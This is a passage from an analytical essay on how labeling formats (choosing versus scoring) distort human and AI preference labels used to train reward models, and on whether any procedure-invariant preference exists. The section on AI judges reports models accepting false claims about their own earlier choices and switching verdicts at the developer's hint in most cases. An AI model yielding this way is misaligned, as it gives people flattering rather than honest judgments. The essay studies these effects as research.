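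Dividing by each person's overall variation does not correct this and can make it worse. If both people also rate five harmless prompts between 0 and 20, the strict person's ratings vary more overall because the gap between their harmful and harmless ratings is larger. The strict person's ratio is then less than a tenth of the lenient person's, even though both see the same differences between the prompts.

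This may explain only part of the correlation, because very lenient people, who rate nearly everything close to 0, should look consistent too. The paper's robustness checks vary the thresholds for counting prompts as similar and differences as large, but not the treatment of ratings at the ends of the scale. Recalculating the ratio without ratings near 0 or 100 would be a simple test, and asking people to rate some prompts twice would be a better one.

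Whatever the cause, this filter removes more lenient people than strict ones, so it changes whose opinion of harm counts. It also keeps anyone who consistently follows an irrelevant cue. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Models that include the format

If pooling hides the format, a developer could record it and let the model estimate its effect. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models of label noise could be extended to cover systematic effects, and they see the role of behavioral science as showing which effects to include. The natural extension is to estimate a separate bonus g_f for each format.

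Labels from choices then reveal u + g_choice, and labels from scores reveal u + g_score. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference between the two bonuses, but it can't determine u or either bonus separately, because there are two known quantities and three unknowns. Each additional format adds one known quantity and one more unknown, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

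The developer has to supply the missing equation as an assumption. In the example with answers A and B, choices favor A by 0.9 and scores favor B by 1.2, and several assumptions fit these labels perfectly:

| Assumption | Estimated preference |
|---|---|
| Choices are unbiased | A by 0.9 |
| Scores are unbiased | B by 1.2 |
| The two biases are equal and opposite | B by 0.15 |
| Both formats favor B by at least 1.5 | A by at least 2.4 |

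A developer should believe the last row, even though it looks contrived, if quick reading strongly favors fluent answers in every format. Collecting more data cannot show which row is correct.

Research on combining types of feedback usually starts from the assumption that different sources could help correct one another's biases, as Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They trained reward models on six types, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behavior and corrections of bad behavior. Their ten tasks were simulations, such as making a robot walk or merging into highway traffic, and software generated all the feedback from each task's known reward. Every type could train a useful reward model. Descriptions, which rate a kind of situation instead of one stretch of behavior, generally worked best, but demonstrations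 worked best in a swimming task.

These results show that the types of feedback can carry different information about a reward. They cannot show that combining the types removes a bias, because all six came from the same reward. For instance, none of the simulated annotators cared more about speed when rating and more about safety when comparing. Metz and colleagues made the feedback less reliable by adding random noise. They acknowledge that real feedback may contain various biases and call for studies with people.

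*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption in a more theoretical form. In its framework, each piece of feedback rules out some possible weights on a task's attributes. The paper proves that comparisons rule out more than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while a comparison can involve any two courses of action. If all the feedback reflects one set of true weights, more feedback can only bring the learner closer to them.

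If the format changes the weights, extra feedback can instead rule out every possible weight. In the earlier example with two answers, let w be the weight on accuracy. People chose A, so w must be at least 0.57, but they gave B the higher score, so w must be at most 0.57. The only value left is 0.57, which matches neither the 0.7 they used when choosing nor the 0.4 they used when scoring. Suppose a second pair has one answer that is a point more accurate and another that is a point more fluent. People would choose the more accurate answer, so w must be at least 0.5, but they would give the more fluent one a higher score, so w must be at most 0.5. No value of w satisfies all four conditions. A learner that allows for random error would treat some of the labels as mistakes and settle on a compromise rather than report a contradiction.

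A developer who has kept a record of the formats can at least see this kind of contradiction, including which attribute the formats disagree on and by how much. When every format puts a pair in the same order, that order needs no correction unless the formats share a bias.

A developer could include factual questions with known answers, measure how much each format over-rewards a fluent mistake, and subtract that amount from the scores on every question. Wu notes that existing methods for correcting noisy labels also depend on identifying the pattern of errors. Subtracting the same amount on every question would assume that a format affects judgments of tact as much as judgments of factual accuracy. For the lung-scan answers, a doctor could check the stated odds of cancer, and the developer could then estimate how easily annotators overlook a wrong figure in each format. The developer still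 wouldn't know how much each format distorts annotators' judgment of how frank the answer should be.

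## Do AI labelers avoid the problem?

An AI labeler is a language model prompted to judge answers. It does not get tired, and it has no memory of earlier items unless they are in the prompt, so a developer can ask it the same question in every format. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use only AI feedback because human labels are costly and hard to collect. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public.

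An AI labeler could improve on people by being more repeatable, giving the same judgment each time it is asked the same question. It could also be less dependent on the procedure, ranking the answers in the same order when asked equivalent questions. Repeatable judgments can still depend on the procedure, because repetition averages out random error but not d_f.

### Scores against choices

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues compared scores with choices on 42,000 pairs of answers and found that the two disagreed about as often for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for people. Their introduction gives an inconsistency rate of 59.4% for GPT-3.5 and 58% for people, but their results table reverses the figures, so the model's rate is probably 58%.

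As with people, most of the disagreement between formats involved ties. One format gave a tie and the other a winner in 49.1% of pairs, while the formats gave opposite winners in only 8.9%. Where both produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time, compared with 34% for people. Some of the ties were due to position effects, because Bansal and colleagues asked for each choice twice, with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed.

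Models newer than GPT-3.5 show the same kind of conflict. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B judge 10,800 pairs. Its scores on a 5-point scale conflicted with its choices in 23.32% of the pairs. That figure includes pairs it judged a tie in only one of the two formats.

Part of the conflict came from coarse scores. Suppose a model gives two answers a 4, but it was 40% likely to give the first a 5 and 40% likely to give the second a 3. The printed scores tie, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang, Song and colleagues used expected scores on a 100-point scale, along with the model's probabilities when it compared answers. This reduced the conflict by more than a third, to 14.89%, without any retraining.

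Developers can also train a judge model to remove the conflict between its scores and its choices. *FairJudge* (2026), for example, describes a method that rewards the model when the two agree. Agreement produced this way is weak evidence that the bias is gone, because a judge that favors long answers only when choosing could reach full agreement by favoring them when scoring too.

For a reward model, format effects are most worrying when they depend on the text. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) edited answers to include features that AI judges tend to like but that do not improve the answers. The edits flipped about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of absolute scores. Coarse scores may explain part of the gap, since a small bias can flip a close choice without moving a score by a whole point. A reward model trained on the choices would still learn to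 reward those features.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a close AI counterpart to the experiments on pricing and choosing bets. They gave six language models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel. They asked the models for the most the person would pay for one item and, separately, how much one offer's price would have to change to make two offers equally attractive.

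Suppose a model answers that a traveler would pay up to $500 for a nonstop flight listed at $420, and up to $350 for a flight with a stop listed at $300. The traveler would gain $80 from the first and $50 from the second, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model answers $100 when asked directly how much cheaper it would have to be, no single set of values fits all the answers. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent disagreements, particularly between these two types of question. However, their test is stricter than procedure invariance because it requires the amounts to match, not only the order.

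Some preferences keep their direction when the prompt changes. *PriceBench* (2026) tested how six models trade off price and quality when making bookings, using four variations on the prompt, including listing the price first and having the model reason in writing before answering. Wherever the benchmark could estimate both effects, no model switched between favoring quality and favoring price. However, all the variations asked for a choice, so the result does not cover a change from choosing to scoring.

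### The same question 50 times

Researchers need to repeat the same judgment to know how much of a conflict between formats is random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) did this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 tasks, each model compared two good answers 50 times and also gave each answer a score out of 10, again 50 times.

When a model judged the same pair of answers repeatedly, an average of 13.6% of its verdicts differed from its most common one. This rate averaged 23.6% in about half the tasks and 2.9% in the others. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can produce a winner even when there is little evidence that the answers differ in quality.

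One stable set of values would also produce near-equal scores and unstable choices, because on the logistic curve two answers of almost equal value each win about half the time. This pattern alone therefore doesn't show a format effect. It would be much better evidence if the labeler consistently chose one answer but consistently scored the other higher. There were also some differences in the scores. Individual scores varied by about 0.6 points, so chance alone would make two averages of 50 scores each differ by about 0.1, and the observed gaps were two to four times that.

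Setting the models' temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from their output, reduced the instability to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining instability to small numerical variations in how the provider runs the models. Answer order could also explain some of it, because the study shuffled which answer came first. A judge that always picked the first answer would contradict itself half the time, even with no randomness in its output.

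*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position effects by showing each pair of options in both orders. The models picked the same position both times in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one option was clearly better, in 14% of those that involved a trade-off, and in 42% of those between options of equal value. Position therefore matters most when the choice is close, as expected of a bias of fixed size.

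The wording of the prompt mattered too. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt meant to be equivalent to the first and had both models judge ten of the tasks 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The speed at which majorities settled in the main experiment suggests that chance would explain only one or two of these changes. But the second prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the two prompts may not have been quite equivalent.

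Majority voting reduces the random part. On average, eleven votes were enough to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. But more votes do not remove the effect of the wording.

### Twelve designs for the same tweets

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) both repeated the labeling and varied the procedure. Seven models labeled the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment, which had used five screen designs. The researchers asked about offensive language and hate speech separately or together, with either question first. They showed one tweet or six at a time, and either asked the model how confident it was or didn't. Each model labeled the tweets three times under each of the 12 resulting designs.

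The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Labels compared | All models (median) | GPT-5.4 (mean) | Mistral Large 3 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same design, repeated | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Same model, different designs | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Model and human majority | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Random error cannot explain the drop from the first row to the second, because for the second row Reiter and colleagues used each model's most common label over three runs, which should be more stable than a single run. A developer who repeated only one design would have found Mistral Large 3 almost as reliable as GPT-5.4 and missed how much more its labels depended on the design.

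Showing the models six tweets at once lowered the share they labeled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking them for their confidence raised it by 2.3 points. The effects also differed between models. Showing six tweets at once raised the share labeled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

These shifts were larger than those among people. Across the six designs that did not ask for confidence, the share of tweets the models labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 points across the five human designs. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7 points. The comparison is rough because the models' designs were not the same as the people's. The shifts could also go in opposite directions. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7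 points.

It is not clear how much of this would affect a reward model, because Reiter and colleagues collected yes-or-no labels, not preferences between answers, and did not train a model on them. The labels are public, so anyone could check which way they changed. If a design only shifts every tweet by the same amount, which would not affect a reward model, nearly all the changed labels should go in the same direction. If many tweets switched from "offensive" to "not offensive" while many others switched the other way, the design must also have changed how the tweets rank by offensiveness.

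Reiter and colleagues argue that a model's stated confidence cannot replace a comparison of designs, partly because showing six tweets at once lowered confidence by 6.6 points for the same tweets. Their figures suggest that confidence can still help find the labels that depend on the design, though it does not show which design to trust. When a tweet whose offensive-language label changed between designs was paired with one whose label did not, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first in 93% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini in only 71%.

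### AI judges told they had chosen the other answer

In the choice blindness experiment, people usually failed to notice that someone had swapped their choice. Wu adapted it to 15 AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu congratulated the judge on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The models did far better than people, but their task was easier because they still had both answers and their own explanation in the conversation, while people had to recognize a text from memory.

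Wu then had the models give only a letter in their first reply. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the letter was still in the conversation. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, while six continued to detect nearly every false claim. Wu infers that some models had been comparing the claim with their earlier reasoning, while others re-examined the answers.

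Ordinary AI labeling has no second message, so the experiment does not show that the first choices were wrong. In another of Wu's conditions, which is closer to a risk in practice, the experimenter correctly stated which answer the model had chosen but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching to the other answer was 91.4%. A labeling prompt that hints at the developer's opinion could have a similar effect, and it would push the labels in the same direction every time.

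### What an AI labeler learned from people

Even an AI labeler with no format effects of its own could pass on a human one. Suppose a developer trained it on human labels collected under procedure f, and now asks it for judgments in format k. Its score for an answer is then roughly

u(A) + g_f(A) + h_k(A)

Here g_f is the bonus that the human procedure gave the answer, and h_k is the bonus from the format of the AI labeler's prompt. A developer can vary k, but doing so doesn't remove g_f, which is already in the model.

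In the lung scan example, suppose people value the frank answer 0.5 more than the cautious one, but the human labeling procedure shifted the labels toward the cautious one by 1. The trained labeler then puts the cautious answer ahead by 0.5. If asking for choices adds 0.2 to that lead and asking for scores subtracts 0.2, the cautious answer leads by 0.7 with choices and 0.3 with scores. The labeler's ranking is repeatable and the same in both formats, but people prefer the frank answer.

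Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, describes human preference data in its summary of the book as "high-noise/low-bias" in contrast to AI-generated data. This is reasonable if human labels are the standard, because an AI labeler can add new biases to the ones it learned. But if the human labeling procedure is itself in question, the claim that human labels have low bias also needs testing.

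When an AI labeler shows a format effect, it may come from people or from the model itself. A model trained on both human scores and human choices may have learned that people reward different things in each. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites research in which side-by-side comparison increased the bias toward length and tone in both people and AI judges, which would fit this explanation. But in the tweet experiment, asking two questions together had opposite effects on people and on the models, which suggests that the models did not simply copy people there.

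Researchers could separate the effects of the human procedure from those of the model or prompt by training one AI labeler on human scores and another on human choices for the same answers, then asking each for both scores and choices. If the labelers differed from each other in both formats, the difference would come from the human procedure. If scores differed from choices in both labelers, the difference would more likely come from the model or the prompt.

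### What cheap judgments make possible

AI labelers do make it much easier to find format effects. Bansal and colleagues paid about $750 for all of GPT-3.5's scores and choices. For Reiter and colleagues, running four designs three times each on all 3,000 tweets cost a total of about $2 with GPT-4o-mini and $33 with GPT-5.4. Showing six tweets at once cut the cost by about 76%, but it also affected the offensive-language labels more than any other design change.

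AI labelers can judge samples large enough to reveal effects that a human study would miss. The random variation in an agreement rate is about 0.2 percentage points with 42,000 independent pairs, compared with about 2 points with 500. Each judgment can also start from an empty conversation, so the labeler cannot repeat an earlier answer from memory, as a person might.

A developer can also easily add answer options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "equal" or "depends" to moral dilemmas, reported how often they did so, and left those answers out of the rankings. Doing the same with preference data would keep a labeler's close calls from being recorded as preferences only because the labeler had to pick a winner.

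These experiments could also make human labeling more efficient. A developer could have an AI labeler judge every pair in several formats, then pay people to judge the pairs where its answers changed with the format, again in more than one format. People should also judge a random sample of the pairs the AI labeler judged consistently, because a bias it learned from earlier human labels could have made it consistent.

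## Is there a preference that every fair way of asking would reveal?

A developer who records the format, corrects for it, or puts the same question to an AI labeler in every format still needs to know what the labels are supposed to measure. Slovic asked how anyone can define a preference, and in what sense it exists, if different procedures rank the options differently. A reward model would avoid this problem if it could learn a procedure-invariant target, one that stays the same under every acceptable labeling procedure. Researchers in economics and psychology have developed three ways to define such a target: keep only the rankings that every procedure produces, look for a hidden quantity behind several measurements, or correct each procedure for its known biases.

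### Keeping only what every procedure agrees on

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they would choose, which is difficult when a person's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed relying only on the choices that don't conflict. They define A as unambiguously chosen over B if people never choose B when A is available, whatever the *ancillary conditions*. Ancillary conditions are features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not count in evaluating it, such as the order of the options or a number people happened to see first.

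Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, independently developed a similar idea. They call the irrelevant information a *frame* and rank A above B if people choose A from the pair in every frame.

We can apply this to the question about the lung scan by adding a third answer, a rambling version of the frank one. Suppose annotators who choose between answers prefer the cautious one to the frank one, and the frank one to the rambling one. Suppose also that those who score answers separately give the frank one 6.0 on average, the rambling one 5.4 and the cautious one 5.0.

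| Pair | Winner by choice | Winner by score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank or rambling | Frank | Frank | Frank |
| Cautious or frank | Cautious | Frank | None |
| Cautious or rambling | Cautious | Rambling | None |

The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. A reward model gives every answer a single number, so it cannot represent this order. Treating "no verdict" as a tie doesn't work here, because if the cautious answer had the same score as each of the other two, those two would also be tied, but the frank answer ranks above the rambling one in both formats.

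The developer could train only on the pairs with a verdict. For these three answers, the loss would depend only on the gap between the scores of the frank and rambling answers, so the cautious answer could get any score. The reward model would still score it, based on whatever it had learned from other prompts. In best-of-n, the developer could safely discard the rambling answer but would need some other reason to pick between the remaining two. Reinforcement learning could push the language model away from rambling, but the verdicts would not determine how frank it should be.

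Many pairs could lose their verdict. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, choices and scores agreed on a winner for only 27.3% of 500 pairs, though random error accounts for some of the disagreement. "Never" is also too strict for noisy labels, since a single misclick would cancel a verdict. A more practical rule is that A beats B if it would win more than half the time under every procedure f:

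u(A) − u(B) + d_f(A,B) > 0 for every f

If every format has to agree, A wins only when people's preference for it is larger than the strongest push toward B. Suppose people value A more by 0.5, but one format pushes them toward B by 1. They will choose B in that format, so there is no verdict if they choose A in any other. If every format pushes them toward B by 1, they will choose B every time, and the verdict will be B even though they prefer A.

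Bernheim and Rangel apply the definition to sets of any size, so it can never produce a circular ranking. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, nobody could choose any of the three when offered all of them, but people do choose one. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs will sometimes declare an option people chose worse than another one available to them. If the procedures hardly affect people's choices, the result is close to an ordinary ranking.

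However, adding a procedure can only remove verdicts, and some procedures would remove nearly all of them. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a consumer who chooses by multiplying how much she likes each product by the number of advertisements she has seen for it. If she likes one product three times as much as another, she will still choose the second after seeing four advertisements for it and one for the first. Enough advertising can make her choose any product, so no product beats another regardless of the advertising, even though she has clear tastes.

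Even when some verdicts survive, they can mix preference with procedure. Suppose an annotator prefers the frank answer but always reads the cautious one first, and sometimes runs out of time before reading the frank one. She picks the frank answer when she has time and the cautious one when she doesn't, so there is no verdict between them. Salant and Rubinstein point out that this kind of ranking treats the order in which she notices the options the same way as the order in which she prefers them.

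Bernheim and Rangel think choices deserve respect for their own sake, and they do not claim to recover a preference behind them. That position makes sense for an economist who wants to avoid overruling people, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. Knowing what the annotators were responding to would help with that.

### A hidden quantity behind several measurements

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure a trait they cannot observe directly, such as honesty. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations.

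For AI answers, the traits could be accuracy and tact, and the methods could be choosing and scoring. A developer would have people judge many answers on both traits using both methods. Before computing correlations, the developer would have to convert the choices into one score per answer, for instance with a Bradley-Terry model. The invented correlations below show two possible results.

| Measurements compared | Mostly the qualities | Mostly the format |
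|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by choice, accuracy by score | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy by choice, tact by choice | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy by choice, tact by score | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should correlate more than measurements that share neither trait nor method, and more than measurements of different traits by the same method. Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another under every method. The first column of numbers meets the first three requirements. The second column fails the third, because people's judgments of accuracy resemble their judgments of tact in the same format more than their judgments of accuracy in the other format.

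Real tests often failed. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. Anyone who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest, but the children may have given the classmates they liked high ratings on everything.

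Most preference datasets cannot support this test, because they measure only overall preference or use only one format. PRISM-X compares several formats, but only for an overall judgment of each conversation. The study of Chinese paintings comes closer, because the same specialists judged five qualities both by scoring and by choosing. If their color judgments agreed more across the two formats than their color and composition judgments agreed within one format, that would be good evidence that they were responding to color itself.

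A bias that all the formats share can pass every part of the test. Suppose accuracy and tact are unrelated, but people judge longer answers to be both more accurate and more tactful, in every format. Let the real quality, the length bonus and random error each have a variance of 1, and let them be independent. Each measurement then has a variance of 3. Two measurements of accuracy share the real quality and the bonus, while a measurement of accuracy and one of tact share only the bonus:

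same quality, different formats: (1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67

different qualities, any format: 1 / 3 = 0.33

These correlations meet all four requirements, although a third of the variation in every measurement comes from length. They would be the same if length had no effect and the true correlation between accuracy and tact were 0.5.

Campbell and Fiske recognized this limitation. When methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise, including those between different traits. They wrote that in practice researchers can perhaps hope only to show that measurements of one trait share something beyond what the methods have in common. That could help a developer distinguish accuracy from tact. It is less useful for identifying a single overall preference, because a general tendency to rate some answers higher on everything could reflect either their real quality or a shared bias.

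Newer statistical methods remove some of the other weaknesses. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses several questions per trait to correct for random error and adds significance tests for the original requirements. It also reports that the statistical model closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea often fails to produce usable estimates, even on simulated data built to suit it, and that experts disagree about which alternative to use. None of this helps with a shared bias, which has to be identified using evidence other than the correlations.

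### Correcting each procedure for known biases

If researchers know how a procedure distorts answers, they can try to undo the distortion. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed this in 2001 for questions about how much people value different states of health.

In one common method, a patient with a chronic illness imagines a treatment that would either cure her or kill her, and says how likely the cure would have to be for her to accept. Put full health at 1, death at 0 and life with the illness at U. If she answers 90%, the standard calculation gives U = 0.9. But people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. If the patient takes her present health as the starting point, the cure is a gain of 1 − U and death a loss of U. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains, which gives

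0.9 × (1 − U) = 2.25 × 0.1 × U, so U = 0.8

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker also corrected for the way people weigh probabilities. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between two methods that should have given the same values.

A developer could correct labels in the same way, but even if the formats then agreed, that would not prove the correction right, because the formats could still share a bias.

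In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach, which they called preference purification. They argued that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell would reveal the agent's real preferences. Psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent. A person who reasoned without mistakes might still want different things in different contexts.

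The annotator judging the lung-scan answers may form her preference only as she answers. If so, she could read both answers carefully, know the medical facts and still reverse her preference, so removing her errors would not remove the reversal. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009), Bernheim likewise objects to theories that infer people's underlying goals from inconsistent choices, because such theories depend on "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about how goals lead to choices.

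Someone can defend correction without believing in a perfectly rational inner self, though. They only need to accept that some responses contain mistakes that the people who gave them would want fixed, such as overlooking a false statement. Identifying those responses is the harder problem.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can solve this problem without further assumptions. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which gives a value from −1 to 1 to every action in every situation, and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's rationality, habits and biases. The behavior, called the *policy*, is a complete list of what the person does in each situation.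 An annotator's policy would include her response to every pair of answers in every format.

The setup is generous to the observer, who already knows the environment and the entire policy, so more data would add nothing. But the observer assumes nothing about the planner, which can be any function from reward functions to policies. The theorem then states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner satisfies

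p(R) = π

The proof is that we can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behavior. That planner fits the behavior perfectly, so the behavior rules out no reward function.

The observer could reply that such a planner is absurd and that we should prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They show that several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation that fits the person's behavior can be. In one, she wants nothing and acts out of habit. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she is doing at every moment. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior, and these contain almost nothing more.

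We also cannot use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their opposites. Suppose the annotator chooses the cautious answer but gives the frank one a higher score. One explanation is that she wants the cautious answer, picks what she wants when choosing, and gives the higher score to what she does not want. Another is that she wants the frank answer, picks what she does not want when choosing, and gives the higher score to what she wants. The second explanation takes hardly any more code than the first, because it only adds two minus signs, one to her goal and one to how she acts on it.

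Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable must be longer than the absurd ones, since it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number moves a price. They could not prove this, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". The argument from reversing the signs does not depend on this conjecture. Both arguments about simplicity assume a sensible programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a chosen explanation takes a single character.

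In theory, if every reward function remains possible, then whatever an AI system does, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible loss. This result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about people, but developers always make some assumptions about them.

People regularly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behavior, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. For example, checking how often each format rewards a wrong figure for the odds of cancer assumes that someone asking about a scan does not want a false figure. The theorem implies that this assumption could not have come from the data, but it does not count against the method.

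### Which procedures count as equivalent?

Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to be consistent across "theoretically equivalent measurement conditions". To apply that test, a developer needs a theory of which conditions are equivalent. Choosing between two answers and scoring a single answer may not be equivalent, because seeing two answers side by side can give the annotator information that one answer alone lacks.

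Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the option from the conditions of choice by imagining that someone else chooses on the person's behalf and checking which features stay the same. If a planner gives someone a red or a green car, the color is part of the option because it matters to the owner whoever picks it. The moment at which the owner would have chosen is not part of the option, because the owner no longer makes the choice.

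This distinction works well for reward models, which also select answers on someone's behalf. An answer's length and bold text belong to the answer because the user will see them. The position of the answers on the labeling screen and the presence of a rejected alternative are conditions of choice, since the user will see neither. Salant and Rubinstein warn that some apparent frames are relevant, as when a matchmaker evaluates the same man for two different women. Similarly, an annotator who prefers one answer for an anxious patient and the other for a doctor is not being inconsistent, because the annotator is judging the texts for different uses.

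The conditions under which an annotator chooses can still change what the annotator knows. Bernheim and Rangel propose using other evidence to identify choices in which people misunderstood their options, and leaving those choices out. In their example, someone picks one option after hearing both described, but picks the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what the person prefers.

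The same reasoning applies to the translators who missed errors in a version they saw alone but marked them when they saw two. They had misunderstood what they were judging at first, so a developer has good reason to prefer the judgment they made after seeing both versions.

The lung-scan answers are less clear, but an experiment could help. In the earlier case, people favored the cautious answer by 0.5 when choosing between the two, but favored the frank one by 0.5 when scoring each separately. A developer could give a new group the facts that the comparison brought out, such as the frank answer's assumption that the patient has never smoked, and have them score each answer alone. If they favored the cautious answer by 0.3, the added information would seem to explain 0.8 of the total difference of 1.0, and the format the other 0.2.

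That calculation would be too simple, however, because telling people about smoking also draws their attention to it, and they may give it more weight than a patient would. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of learning a fact from the effect of being made to think about it. Also, some of the information a comparison provides is not useful, as in the example of the two loudspeakers.

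Asking annotators which of their two responses they stand by would only add another procedure. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if this choice conflicts with an earlier one, someone has to justify giving it more weight, and using another choice to settle that would raise the same question.

All three definitions depend on this judgment. In the example with three answers, applying the definition of unambiguous choice to both formats shows only that the frank answer beats the rambling one. A developer who leaves out separate scores because the annotators lacked information gets a complete ranking from the same definition, with the cautious answer first. If the developer instead leaves out side-by-side choices because users see only one answer, the ranking is still complete, but the cautious answer comes last.

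Campbell and Fiske's test requires researchers to decide what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. They illustrated this with 1936 data from six tests, which measured memory, comprehension and vocabulary with either social or abstract material. If social intelligence is the trait and the three skills are methods of measuring it, the correlations do not support a separate social intelligence. If the skills are the traits and the type of material is the method, the same correlations give some support for treating comprehension and vocabulary as distinct abilities. Likewise, a liking for reassuring answers is a bias if the developer wants to measure accuracy, but part of the target if the developer wants to measure comfort.

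Correcting for bias requires the same decision. Reducing the patient's 0.9 to 0.8 means treating her extra concern about losses as a distortion. If losing her present health would really harm her that much more than a cure would help her, the original figure was right and the correction removed part of her preference.

Hardly anyone would defend a ranking that depends on which answer appeared on the left or on an arbitrary number the annotator had just seen. If a developer counts as fair only procedures that differ in such ways, a common preference may well exist for many pairs of answers, and randomizing those features is a reasonable way to estimate it. But choosing between answers and scoring them differ in what the annotator knows, what she thinks about and how closely her situation resembles the user's, so people can reasonably disagree about whether she is answering the same question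 in both cases.

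## If no target is independent of procedure, which procedure should a reward model follow?

After a developer removes the obvious distortions, people may still choose the cautious answer about the lung scan over the frank one when they compare them, but score the frank one higher when they see each alone. The developer needs a reason to prefer one procedure to the other to decide which ranking to train on.

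### Judging answers the way users read them

Someone who asks an AI model about a scan usually sees one answer. An annotator who compares two answers may react to a difference that no user will notice, as in the loudspeaker example. If the aim is to satisfy the person who reads the answer, annotators should also see one answer at a time, and they rate the frank answer higher when they do.

A developer can match the labeling procedure to the user's purpose as well as to the number of answers the user sees. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged answers to their own past questions and picked the one they would prefer to receive. They knew why they had asked, which a hired annotator has to guess. But they saw two answers side by side, while a user usually sees only one.

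Which answer is better can depend on the purpose. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), point out that the best response to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples, paired so that the better of two answers changes with the stated context. A reward model that did not see the context picked the right answer 51% of the time, about chance. The same model got 86.7% right when it saw the context, and a version trained on such examples got 98.5%. The examples were meant to be easy once the context is known, so real users' situations would probably be harder.

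Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on the error in the gap between two answers' scores. If c is the true context and c′ is the one the reward model assumes, then

error ≤ |true gap in c − predicted gap in c| + |predicted gap in c − predicted gap in c′|

Suppose anxious patients prefer the cautious answer by 1 point and doctors prefer the frank one by 2 points. A reward model that has learned both preferences but mistakes a patient for a doctor will misjudge the gap between the answers by 3 points. Telling both the annotators and the reward model who is asking would remove this source of error.

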